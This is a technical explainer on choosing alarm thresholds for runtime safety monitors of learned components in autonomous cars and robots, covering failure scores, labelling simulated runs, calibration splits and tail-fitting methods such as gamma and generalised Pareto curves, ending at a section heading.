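# Setting alarm thresholds for safety monitors from simulated runs of autonomous systems

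## What a safety monitor's threshold does

A safety monitor watches an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or robot arm, while it runs and raises an alarm when it estimates that a failure is likely. Engineers add monitors because neural networks now handle much of the perception and control in these systems, and a network that did well on its training examples can still fail in fog, on an unfamiliar road or with a new kind of object. Nobody can list all of these cases beforehand, so the system has to be checked during operation.

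Most monitors reduce the situation to one number, the score, and recompute it many times a second. When the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the system starts its fallback, which may be braking, landing or handing control to a person. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) adds another option, switching to a less efficient component that engineers trust more.

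By convention, a higher score means more danger. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule: the monitor raises an alarm if f(w) > λ, where w is the last stretch of observations and actions, f computes the score and λ is the threshold. Some natural measures of danger fall as danger rises. For example, the clearance to the next car shrinks as a crash comes closer, so the score is the clearance with a minus sign in front.

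### One alarm, from camera to fallback

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars that steer by camera. The steps from image to alarm are few enough to follow in full.

Each new camera frame goes into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The training images all came from ordinary driving, so the autoencoder rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones poorly. The monitor scores each frame by averaging the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the real image and the rebuilt one. A single odd frame could raise the score when nothing is wrong, so the monitor averages the scores of the last several frames and compares that average with the threshold.

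In one drive, the simulated weather changed from lap to lap. The score stayed low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer kept to the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night, the score passed the threshold and the car drove off the road. In a finished product, passing the threshold would trigger an alarm that calls on a human driver or starts an automatic procedure to bring the car to a safe state. Stocco and Calzana computed the alarms afterwards from recorded images and did not build a system to respond to them.

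A run, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode, is one execution of the system from start to end, simulated or real. A normal run takes place in the intended conditions and ends without a failure. In a failing run, the system breaks a stated safety requirement, such as staying on the road. The system's operating conditions are its software version, its tasks, and the places, weather and traffic in which it runs.

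### What the score can measure

SelfOracle's reconstruction error depends only on the camera image, so it would stay low on a familiar-looking road even if the network that steers the car had a serious fault.

Other monitors therefore use the driving model's own uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested two ways to measure this uncertainty in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. In Monte Carlo dropout, the network processes the same image several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. In a deep ensemble, several copies of the network, each trained from a different random start, process the same image. The score in both methods is the spread of the outputs. Grewal and colleagues report that these scores caught 6 to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that uses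 the driving network's attention maps. Both methods require more computation because the car has to run several passes or several networks instead of one.

A third kind of score measures how far the present input, or the network's internal representation of it, lies from training examples of ordinary operation. A robot's policy, the learned program that turns observations into actions, can still succeed on unfamiliar input, so an alarm based on distance may be false. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested such scores on simulated robots that had to close a box. When Agia changed the size and proportions of the objects, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three distance-based scores raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

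Engineers with access to the policy's internal state and to examples of failure can train a small network to compute a failure score from that state. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains the small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks. When the score passes the threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over.

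The remaining kind is a forecast of a physical safety margin. Sharifi and colleagues study a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. Their margin is the distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, so an aircraft 1 metre off has a value of −4, and any value of zero or above is a violation. A neural network forecasts a range of values for the next moments, and the monitor uses the pessimistic end of that range. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) compares simpler forecasts of this type, which extend every vehicle's path at constant speed, with a score taken from the car's controller. The controller plans by solving an optimisation problem in which other vehicles are constraints, and the solution includes a measure of how much effort each constraint requires. That effort is near zero for a car stopped close to an obstacle and large for a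 car approaching it fast from the same distance.

### Four outcomes and the time to act

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether a failure follows. The counts below are for SelfOracle, using the best-known of its autoencoders, in drives with added darkness, rain, snow and fog. Each case counted is a window of about three seconds of driving.

| | A failure follows | No failure follows |
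|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Caught failure: 405 | False alarm: 1,027 |
| No alarm, or too late | Miss: 121 | Correct silence: 7,622 |

The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 1,027 out of 8,649, or 12%. The miss rate is the share of failures for which no alarm came early enough to act on, here 121 out of 526, or 23%. Although the false alarm rate is 12%, 72% of the alarms in this table are false, because safe windows outnumber dangerous ones by about sixteen to one. That share would be higher on a real road, where failures are far rarer than in these drives.

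A false alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. At the same threshold, SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions, which at twenty windows per minute is roughly one false alarm per minute of driving. Agia counts runs instead, so a single alarm at any point in a successful run makes the whole run a false alarm. A 5% rate then means that 19 out of 20 successful runs finish without any alarm, which is a much stronger result than a 5% rate over windows or single frames.

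Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure it warns of. How much is enough depends on the fallback. Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm only if it left a fixed gap of just over four seconds before the crash. Chahine and colleagues set a separate deadline for each simulated collision, at the last moment when braking could still prevent it, and required the alarm to come at least 0.1 seconds before that. In 78 of the 309 preventable collisions in their test set, neither the distance-based detectors nor the effort score gave a warning in time. All 78 did produce an alarm, so counting alarms without checking their timing would have put the miss rate at zero. The median alarm came 0.05 seconds after the deadline.

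Claims of early warning therefore need careful reading. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports early alarms in 48% of failing runs on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 39% for a monitor that is not updated after training. It counts an alarm as early if it comes sooner than the fastest successful run of the same task would finish, by which time the failing run may already be beyond recovery. *RESCUE* (2026) compares alarm times with the last point at which a failing robot can still recover. In one of its test settings, alarms from a *SAFE*-type monitor were no better timed than random alarms.

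### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a monitor has scored 20 safe cases and 20 cases that came shortly before a failure. The numbers in this sketch are invented. Each letter is one case.

```
score    safe cases    cases before a failure
  1      ooo
  2      ooooo
  3      ooooo         x
  4      oooo          xx
  5      oo            xxx
  6      o             xxxxx
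  7                    xxxxx
  8                    xxxx
```

The scores of safe and dangerous cases overlap between 3 and 6. With the threshold at 4, every case that scores 5 or more sets off an alarm, which gives 3 false alarms and 3 misses. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to 1 but increases misses to 6. At 6 there are no false alarms, but the monitor misses 11 of the 20 dangerous cases. At 3 there is only 1 miss, but there are 7 false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some safe cases score higher than some dangerous ones.

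SelfOracle's error rates changed in the same way when Stocco and Calzana raised the threshold. The false alarm rate in normal conditions fell from 4.6% to 0.2% of windows, or from about one false alarm a minute to about one every 25 minutes, while the miss rate rose from 23% to 44%. Many papers label such settings by a tolerance, usually written α, instead of the threshold itself. A lower α gives a higher threshold and fewer false alarms (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, *SAFECAST*, 2026).

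Only a better score reduces the overlap between the scores of safe and failing cases. This overlap is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one; 50% is guessing and 100% is complete separation. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests, the small network reached 81.4% and the best distance-based score 81.3% on tasks that had supplied training runs. On new tasks, the network reached 78.0% and the distance-based score 73.9%. Scores based on the probabilities that the robot model gave its own outputs were close to guessing, at 48 to 56% on the familiar tasks. So the success of uncertainty scores in lane keeping does not extend to every machine or every way of measuring uncertainty.

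A monitor with a high ROC-AUC can still have a poorly set threshold. In *RESCUE*, one monitor ranked failures well, but its threshold, which was meant to give 5% false alarms, gave 26.5% on the test runs. Conformal calibration sets the threshold to the score at a chosen rank among held-out runs. This can guarantee a bound on an error rate, but only under certain conditions on where the runs come from.

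How many false alarms to accept for one fewer miss depends on the consequences of each. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, divide these consequences into the hazard the monitor removes, the hazard that remains despite it, and the useful work lost to its interventions. The two hazard terms add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. False alarms seem potentially dangerous when they make a car brake hard in fast traffic, though Stocco and Calzana regard them as uncomfortable but harmless. Guerin and colleagues allow for alarms that make the system less safe.

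### Why the runs come from a simulator

Measuring how many failures a threshold would miss requires examples of failures, and real recordings seldom contain any. The driving recordings that the online school Udacity published include no crashes and no cars leaving the road. Stocco and Calzana instead used Udacity's simulator, where a crash only requires a restart. They ran three driving networks on three tracks in eight kinds of conditions, for a total of 72 simulations.

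The simulator also labels failures exactly. Its physics engine registers every contact between the car and its surroundings, so a short program can record the frame in which the car hits something or leaves the road, without anyone having to judge it from video.

The third advantage is that runs can be repeated exactly. In the simulator that Chahine and colleagues used, the same starting conditions reproduce the same run to the last bit. They reran the 85 collisions that only the effort score had flagged in time, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the braking prevented 82 of them. This experiment would be impossible on a road. They have not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm, so it is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the timing.

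The simulator may differ from the real world, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. A threshold fits the scores in the runs used to set it, and Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that it can become unreliable when runs in use look different. A simulator can also make a monitor seem better than it is for less obvious reasons. SelfOracle predicted crashes almost as well six seconds ahead as shortly before they happened. Stocco and Calzana suspect this is because the bad weather on their own tracks builds up smoothly by design, which gives signs of a crash well in advance.

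To set a threshold, an engineer first collects and labels runs, keeping some out of the monitor's training as a calibration set used only for setting the threshold. The engineer then checks the threshold on fresh runs. Chahine and colleagues, for example, tuned their thresholds on 500 simulated scenarios and opened the 2,000 test scenarios only after fixing every value. Next, the engineer has to transfer the threshold to the real machine, where scores may be higher or lower than in simulation, and maintain it for as long as the machine is in service, because new software, routes and seasons can shift the scores again.

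## Choosing and labelling the simulated runs

### Stating the failure as a broken requirement

Counting a monitor's misses requires a definition of failure that the simulator can detect. Stocco and colleagues, who developed SelfOracle, said a driving failure occurs when the car breaks one of its requirements because of the network's outputs. They chose two requirements, that the car hits nothing and that it stays on the road. They rejected defining failure by the output itself, for example as a steering angle too far from the correct one, because nobody knows the correct angle for a new scene, and an angle that suits a bend at 60 mph does not suit it at 30. Their definition would also allow requirements about comfort, such as no harsh braking, but those would need their own threshold.

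Writing the requirement as a formula removes any doubt about which runs break it. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) simulated a car following another car, and required the distance d between them to satisfy 5 < d < 15 at every moment. A program checks each recorded run against the formula and labels it safe or unsafe. The monitor never receives d, whose exact value is available only in the simulator, and uses what the car can measure, such as the number of black pixels in the camera image. Falling far behind is not dangerous in itself, but Nesterini and colleagues included the upper limit because the follower drops back after hitting an obstacle. The formula therefore also labels a run unsafe if the car merely loses its leader, so a threshold tuned on these labels is partly tuned to predict losing the leader.

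Another decision is whether to count violations that the tested car did not cause. *DynNPC* (2024), a tool that makes simulated traffic provoke collisions, counts the violations caused by the tested car separately from the rest. If another vehicle runs into the back of a well-driven car, the monitor may have had nothing to detect, and including such cases raises the miss rate at every threshold.

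A drive through heavy snow in which the car stays on the road belongs with the safe cases, because unusual conditions alone are not a failure. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Each run also needs its own label, even when it repeats a scenario, because *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that a driving system can behave slightly differently each time.

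### Labelling the time before a failure

A run that ends in a crash usually contains a good deal of ordinary driving, and an alarm during that part is a false alarm. The labels therefore have to divide up time within the run. Stocco and colleagues did this for SelfOracle by working backwards from each failure. Their simulator recorded about 10 to 12 frames a second. For a crash at frame 200, the scheme gives these labels:

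| Frames | Label | What an alarm here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 90–119, and earlier blocks of 30 | Normal window | False alarm |
| 120–149 | Anomalous window | Caught failure |
| 150–199 | Reaction period | Nothing, because it is too late |
| 201–260 | Healing period | Nothing, because the car is recovering |

The reaction period of 50 frames, a little over four seconds, is the time the fallback would need to react. The healing period of 60 frames gives the car time to get safely back on the road, so that the aftermath of one crash is not mistaken for ordinary driving or for a warning of the next crash.

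Changing the reaction period can change how an alarm is counted, even when the monitor and its threshold stay the same. Suppose the monitor's only alarm comes at frame 160. With a 50-frame reaction period, this crash is a miss. With a 20-frame period, the anomalous window moves to frames 150–179, so the same alarm catches the failure. Now suppose the only alarm comes at frame 100. With the 50-frame period, it is a false alarm and the crash is a miss, but with an 80-frame period it is a correct warning.

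The scheme also excludes some failures. A crash counts only if at least 140 clean frames (about 12 to 14 seconds) separate it from the previous crash, because the healing period, anomalous window and reaction period must all fit between them. This rule may explain much of the difference between the 765 crashes and off-road episodes in the data set of Stocco and colleagues and the 526 covered by their main results. They also ignored further false alarms immediately after a false alarm, because the fallback would already be running. The number of safe windows therefore depends on the threshold, with 8,649 at the lower of their two thresholds and 11,827 at the higher.

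Grewal and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. Their recordings came from machines with different frame rates, so they defined the windows in seconds instead of frames. They scored the same monitors one, two and three seconds before each failure. SelfOracle caught 94% of failures at one second, 79% at two and 64% at three. ThirdEye, the monitor based on attention maps, caught 93%, 89% and 82%. The two monitors were about equally good at catching failures one second ahead, but ThirdEye led by 18 points at three seconds. It also raised many more false alarms at all three times.

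*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) used a simpler rule for Apollo, Baidu's full driving system, running in the CARLA simulator. It labelled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds, and safe otherwise. This rule has no reaction period, so an alarm a tenth of a second before impact counts as correct. It also penalises warnings given more than three seconds before a collision. In the motorway scenario, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, so at least half of the warnings began on frames labelled safe.

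Nesterini and colleagues labelled whole runs. They cut the last 100 simulation steps from every run and had the monitor predict the outcome from the rest. When they cut only 50 steps, their monitor predicted every outcome correctly in a scenario where a car must avoid traffic cones. They were wary of this result and suggested that 50 steps may be too little time to avoid the crash.

Before looking at any results, whoever sets the threshold should measure how long the machine's fallback takes and make the reaction period at least that long.

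### Counting and splitting by run

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues recorded 20 frames a second, and their monitor takes the last five as input, so two successive inputs share four frames. If an engineer splits the frames at random into a training set and a calibration set, almost every calibration frame will closely resemble a training frame. The monitor will then do better on the calibration set than on a new run. A monitor like SelfOracle, which is trained to reconstruct normal images, would reconstruct these calibration frames unusually well, so their scores would be too low. A threshold set just above those scores would raise too many false alarms in use.

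The remedy is to assign whole runs to one set or the other. Cheng and colleagues ran 12 hours of simulation for each of their two scenarios and used the first six hours for training. They divided the runs from the other six hours between a validation set for choosing thresholds and a test set three times as large. Reruns of one scenario, or copies with small changes, should also stay together, since they can leak information between sets in the same way.

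Counting frames also makes the sample look much bigger than it is. The motorway training set had 43,128 frames but 107 runs. Its 1,778 unsafe frames came from 36 collisions, about 49 frames each. If the monitor tends to catch or miss all the frames before a collision together, the sample size for estimating the miss rate is 36 collisions, and a margin of error calculated from 1,778 frames would be about seven times too narrow.

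In the motorway scenario, Cheng and colleagues used 25 validation runs, with about 10,000 safe frames, to choose a threshold that would give false alarms in 5% of safe frames. If those frames were independent, chance would typically shift the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, but the precision and recall they report for the test runs imply a rate of about 7%. A threshold meant to give 1% gave nearly 2%. Twenty-five runs were probably too few to set either threshold accurately, however many frames they contained. In the second scenario, a crossing without traffic lights, they had 45 validation runs, and both false alarm rates were slightly below target.

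The same results look very different when counted by run instead of by frame. At the threshold intended to flag 5% of safe frames, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 25 test runs that ended in a collision, but also in 42 of the 50 that did not. An operator who had to respond to every alarm would care more about those 42 runs.

Counting by run still requires a rule about when an alarm must occur. If any alarm during a failing run counts as a success, a monitor can score well by raising alarms at random. Cheng and colleagues tested an autoencoder monitor modelled on SelfOracle, which raised an alarm in 24 of the 25 colliding runs. It also raised one in every collision-free run, and it flagged only 11% of the frames that preceded a collision. A monitor built on safe-distance rules was counted as detecting three collisions solely because of alarms on frames labelled safe. The engineer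 should therefore count runs, but credit an alarm only if it falls within a window fixed beforehand.

### Where the failing runs come from

Random sampling can produce very few failures. Nesterini and colleagues drew starting conditions at random and got unsafe outcomes in about 15% of runs in the car-following scenario and 5% in the traffic-cone scenario. Their test sets had 400 runs each, so the traffic-cone set contained only about 20 failures, and each one the monitor missed raised its miss rate by about five percentage points.

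Engineers therefore often search for failures. A search program changes the speeds and positions in a scenario, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash, and repeats. This yields many failures quickly, but the number found depends on the search and its settings. In *DynNPC*, one setting is the distance at which surrounding cars start to react. The tool found the most violations caused by the tested car at 20 metres, the smallest distance tested. At larger distances it found fewer and less varied violations of this kind, but they made up a greater share of all the violations found.

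Sampling without a search can also misrepresent how often events naturally occur. Cheng and colleagues sampled uniformly within scenarios modelled on common types of crash, and 34% of their motorway training runs and 77% of their crossing training runs ended in a collision.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of safe runs. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half the runs fail, but fewer than 2% are if one run in a thousand fails. A threshold that looks sensible on the first set of runs could therefore be unusable on the second. Miss rates can also mislead, because a search for failures may find the same kind repeatedly, and a monitor that recognises that kind will seem to miss very little. Reweighting the runs can correct for this where the natural frequencies are known.

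Such runs are still useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends setting thresholds by testing systematically around known failure modes, on the grounds that a formal specification alone cannot supply the right value. These tests show how the score changes as the system goes from safe to unsafe, but not how often that happens in service.

Extra failing runs can also improve the score itself. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to collect more training runs, giving each six more hours of simulation, and then tested the retrained monitors on unsafe frames that the original monitor had missed. In the motorway scenario, with the threshold set to target 5% false alarms, the monitor retrained on uniformly sampled runs caught 13.5% of those frames, and the one retrained on runs from a search for crashes caught 12.9%. Searching for runs on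 which the monitor made large errors raised this to 31.2%. The search for crashes did no better than uniform sampling, perhaps because many of the crashes it found were ones the monitor could already predict. The validation and test sets were sampled uniformly throughout. It is sensible to use searched runs for training and to set the threshold on runs sampled in a known way.

Choosing runs for variety causes a similar problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. It chose its cases for diversity, not in proportion to how often they occur in natural driving, so it warns against reading its error rates as estimates for cars on the road.

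### Which data to tune on

An engineer who knows which hazard the machine will meet can include examples of it when setting the threshold. But monitors are usually meant to catch hazards that nobody foresaw, and then it is less clear which examples to include. Dang, Delmas and colleagues compared the options in a large experiment on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024).

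They built 24 monitors by combining three image collections, two network designs and four ways of computing a score. Two collections contain small photographs of objects and animals, and the third contains house numbers. Each monitor had to reject the pictures that its network classified wrongly and accept the rest, whether or not a picture looked unusual. Dang and colleagues then exposed every monitor to nine threats:

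- three sets of pictures from categories or collections the network had not learned;
- three distortions, namely changed brightness, coarse pixels and blur;
- three attacks, which alter pictures deliberately to cause errors.

Each of the nine threats was the target in turn, meaning the threat the monitor would face in the final test. The threshold was set using one of four tuning sets: normal pictures only, normal pictures plus the target threat, normal pictures plus the other eight threats, or normal pictures plus all nine threats. The final test always used normal pictures and target examples that were not in the tuning set. Combining 24 monitors, nine targets and four tuning sets gave 864 cases.

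To choose a threshold, they tried every possible value on the tuning set and kept the one with the best result on a single measure. They began with F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of errors caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of the 864 cases, F1 led to a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every picture in the final test. An invented tuning set of 100 pictures, 80 of them misclassified, shows how this can happen:

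| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Moderate | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When most of the cases are errors, rejecting everything gives perfect recall and decent precision, so F1 prefers it to a useful threshold. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to keep F1 but repeat examples of the rarer class until the two classes were closer in number. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions accepted, or one minus the false alarm rate:

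g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

A monitor that rejects everything has zero specificity, so its g-mean is also zero. The share of errors in the tuning set does not affect the g-mean. The rebalanced F1 gave lower thresholds than the g-mean, which caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

When failures are rare, accuracy (the share of all cases judged correctly) can be high even for a monitor that misses every failure. In the car-following tests of Nesterini and colleagues, two older methods classified every run as safe and still reached 83% accuracy.

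Normal pictures plus pictures of the target threat gave the best thresholds under both measures. Adding the eight other threats to that set made the results worse, and with those eight included, removing the target made no significant difference.

For an unknown threat, the best choice of tuning data depended on the measure. Normal pictures plus other threats beat normal pictures alone under the rebalanced F1, but lost to them under the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the best version of each. Normal pictures with the g-mean won when they judged the final test by g-mean, and the two tied when they judged it by F1. They recommend tuning on normal data with the g-mean when the threat is unknown. These comparisons rest on rankings across many cases, so they show which choice tends to win but not by how much.

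One case gives an idea of the size, though Dang and colleagues picked it because the tuning sets differed so much there. All three thresholds below apply to the same monitor with the same scores, and all three come from the g-mean:

| Tuning set | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 91% | 32% |
| Normal and target threat | 88% | 29% |
| Normal and eight other threats | 61% | 16% |

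The other threats included distorted pictures that the network still classified correctly but which received high danger scores. Choosing the threshold by g-mean led to a higher threshold, which avoided rejecting these pictures, but the monitor then missed 39% of all the errors in the final test.

This advice needs some care when applied to driving. The networks got between 7% and 27% of the "normal" pictures wrong, depending on the collection and network, and recall could not be calculated without those errors. Normal runs of a car contain no failures by definition, so they cannot be used to calculate a g-mean. The closest equivalent to the normal pictures is a random sample of runs in the intended conditions, including the occasional failures. Pictures also have no lead time, and a car's network can produce many wrong outputs without causing a crash.

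Later tests on full driving systems answer only part of the question. Cheng and colleagues always tuned and tested within the same scenario, which corresponds to knowing the target threat, and did not try a motorway threshold at the crossing. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system with a component that rejects dangerous manoeuvres, and reports results at several thresholds on 34 simulated routes. There were six collisions at the most lenient setting and two at the chosen setting. A much stricter setting reduced collisions to one, but the car ran out of time on eight routes, compared with two at the chosen setting. The settings just either side of the chosen one led to four and five collisions, so with only 34 routes its advantage may be partly luck, and *AutoAgent0* does not claim that the value is best elsewhere. No one seems to have compared all four tuning sets on driving runs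 yet.

For now, the choice of conditions has to rest on a safety analysis of the particular machine, which both Dang and colleagues and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommend. If the analysis identifies fog as a hazard for a delivery robot, for example, foggy runs belong in the tuning set. Dang and colleagues' results give no reason to add snow, glare and sensor faults merely for variety.

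## Setting a threshold from normal runs alone

When failures are unknown or too few to tune on, an engineer can record the system working normally and place the threshold above nearly all the scores from those runs. The engineer chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, α, and sets the threshold at the score that normal operation exceeds only that often. This limits false alarms in conditions like the recorded ones, but it doesn't limit misses, because the miss rate depends on how far an approaching failure raises the score, which can't be measured without failing runs.

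A tolerable α is usually small, so the threshold falls in the upper tail of the distribution, where there are few scores to estimate it from. The engineer can read the threshold directly off the recorded scores, fit a curve to all of them, or fit a curve to only the highest ones. These methods tend to give similar thresholds when α is 5%, but can give very different ones when α is 0.01%.

### Reading the threshold off the scores

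The simplest choice is an empirical percentile. With 1,000 normal scores and α = 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten exceed it. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its accuracy depends on how many scores lie above the threshold. If the scores are independent and k of them lie above it, the true false alarm rate will typically differ from α by about α/√k. With ten, that is about 30% of α, so the true rate would typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. With only one, the error is about as large as α itself.

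Above the highest recorded score, the estimated false alarm rate is zero, however short the recording. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues rejected the raw scores as a basis for SelfOracle's threshold for this reason. Neighbouring frames also have similar scores, so k should count separate episodes of high scores, not frames. Ten such episodes seems a sensible minimum for trusting a percentile. (Conformal calibration also uses a ranked score, but adds a guarantee.)

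### Fitting a curve to all the scores

SelfOracle's threshold comes from a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail. Its density at a score x is

f(x) = r^s · x^(s−1) · e^(−rx) / Γ(s)

where s is the shape, r is the rate and Γ(s) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is s/r and the standard deviation is √s/r. The fitting program looks for the values of s and r that make the recorded scores most probable. The threshold is then the point with probability α above it:

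λ = F⁻¹(1 − α)

where F(x) is the probability of a score no higher than x.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its short codes. On normal images, the fit had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean score is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

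Stocco, Calzana and colleagues use β for the rate in the density formula and for its inverse in the fitting formula. The value 392 is a rate, but many statistics programs take the inverse, called the scale, which here is 1/392, or about 0.00255. Entering 392 as the scale would give a 5% threshold of about 8,600, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

The theoretical case for the gamma distribution is only approximate. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues assume that each pixel's error is normally distributed and treat the sum of the squared errors as gamma-distributed, which is exact only if the errors are independent and equally variable. An image has thousands of pixels, and if their errors were independent, the average squared error would vary far less from frame to frame than it does. Only 30 such errors would produce a gamma distribution with a shape of 15. The gamma is therefore best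 treated as a convenient curve whose fit has to be checked, especially in the right tail.

A fitted curve can give a threshold for any α, including rates that the recording is too short to show. But most of the scores lie in the middle of the distribution and largely determine the fit, while the tail follows from the assumed formula. Suppose the true scores follow a lognormal distribution, another common right-skewed curve, with the same mean and standard deviation as SelfOracle's gamma. The two curves look much alike in the middle, but thresholds from the gamma would give these false alarm rates:

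| Intended rate | Threshold from the gamma | Actual rate if scores are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 0.23% |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.044% |

At 5%, the wrong curve hardly matters. At 0.01%, it gives more than four times as many false alarms as intended.

### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value theory avoids choosing a curve for the whole distribution. The engineer picks a fairly high score u, such as the one that 5% of normal scores exceed, and fits a curve only to the amounts by which scores exceed it. For a very wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. If p is the share of scores above u, the threshold is

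λ = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where σ sets the typical size of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes λ = u + σ ln(p/α). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative one means that the scores have an upper limit.

The tail fit's main weakness is that ξ is hard to estimate. With 500 independent scores above u, the estimate could easily be off by 0.1. If u = 0.056, p = 5% and σ = 0.0056, values close to those of SelfOracle's gamma, changing ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the threshold only from 0.064 to 0.066 for a 1% false alarm rate, but from 0.082 to 0.104 for a 0.01% rate. A tail fit is therefore useful for going somewhat beyond the data, perhaps to false alarm rates ten times lower than a percentile can support. Its main advantage over the gamma is that the engineer can see the uncertainty by calculating the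 threshold for each plausible ξ.

Clustered high scores are a problem here too. The usual remedy is to keep only the highest score in each cluster and define p and α per cluster instead of per frame. None of the three methods can account for conditions missing from the recordings. If every normal run took place at midday, no curve fitted to the scores will predict the effect of a low sun.

### From a share of frames to alarms per hour

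A false alarm rate per frame says little about what an operator will experience. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so a 1% rate means about 360 frames over the threshold. If these were scattered independently, one would occur every ten seconds on average. In practice they cluster, because whatever raises the score, such as a shadow across the road, stays in view for a while. If a typical cluster contains 30 frames over the threshold, 360 frames make 12 alarms an hour. If it contains 10, they make 36. The engineer can measure the typical cluster in the normal runs and use

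false alarms per hour = frames per hour × α / frames per cluster

If false alarms come in clusters of 30 frames, one false alarm an hour requires an α of 1 in 1,200, or 0.08%. One false alarm in 100 hours requires an α of 1 in 120,000. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues had 41,546 training images from the car's central camera, which is about an hour of driving at their frame rate. A recording of that length contains about one cluster above a threshold set for one false alarm an hour, so any stricter threshold depends on the fitted curve.

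The score may also be too weak for such a strict threshold. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues give 0.1% and 0.01% as examples of acceptable false alarm rates, but in their tests SelfOracle caught almost no failures when the rate was set below 1%.

### Smoothing changes the threshold

SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over the last k frames. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues found that the results changed little for any k between 4 and 15. But they fitted the gamma distribution to single-frame errors, which vary more than averages do. If 5% of single-frame errors exceed a threshold, the share of averages that exceed it will therefore not be 5%.

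The size of the effect depends on how similar neighbouring frames are. If the last ten errors were always identical, averaging would change nothing and the 0.056 threshold would still give a 5% false alarm rate. If they were independent, the averages would exceed 0.056 less than once in a million frames, and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate would be about 0.044. Real driving lies in between, so a threshold fitted to single frames is too high for smoothed scores, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught at the intended false alarm rate.

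It also reacts later than necessary. Suppose the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.070 and stays there. A ten-frame average needs six frames to pass 0.056, but only two to pass 0.044. If the error rises only to 0.050, the average never reaches 0.056.

The solution is to process the normal scores exactly as the monitor will process them in use before fitting the curve. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) did this for an attention-map monitor. It divided the scores into short windows, reduced each window to a single number and fitted a gamma distribution to those numbers.

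Stocco and colleagues tried both the average and the maximum score in each window. The maximum responds to a brief spike, but it also leads to a higher threshold, because the largest of several normal scores is higher than a typical one. They note that one cannot tell from theory which effect is stronger. In their tests the maximum was clearly better. One version of ThirdEye caught 99% of failures with the maximum and 67% with the average, while SelfOracle caught 86% and 61%. Precision was also higher with the maximum in both cases. These failures came with a few seconds' notice at most, which may favour a score that reacts to spikes.

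Another flaw in SelfOracle's fit is that the errors came from the same images that trained the autoencoder, so they were unusually low. This lowers the threshold, which may have partly offset the effect of smoothing.

### What SelfOracle's thresholds caught

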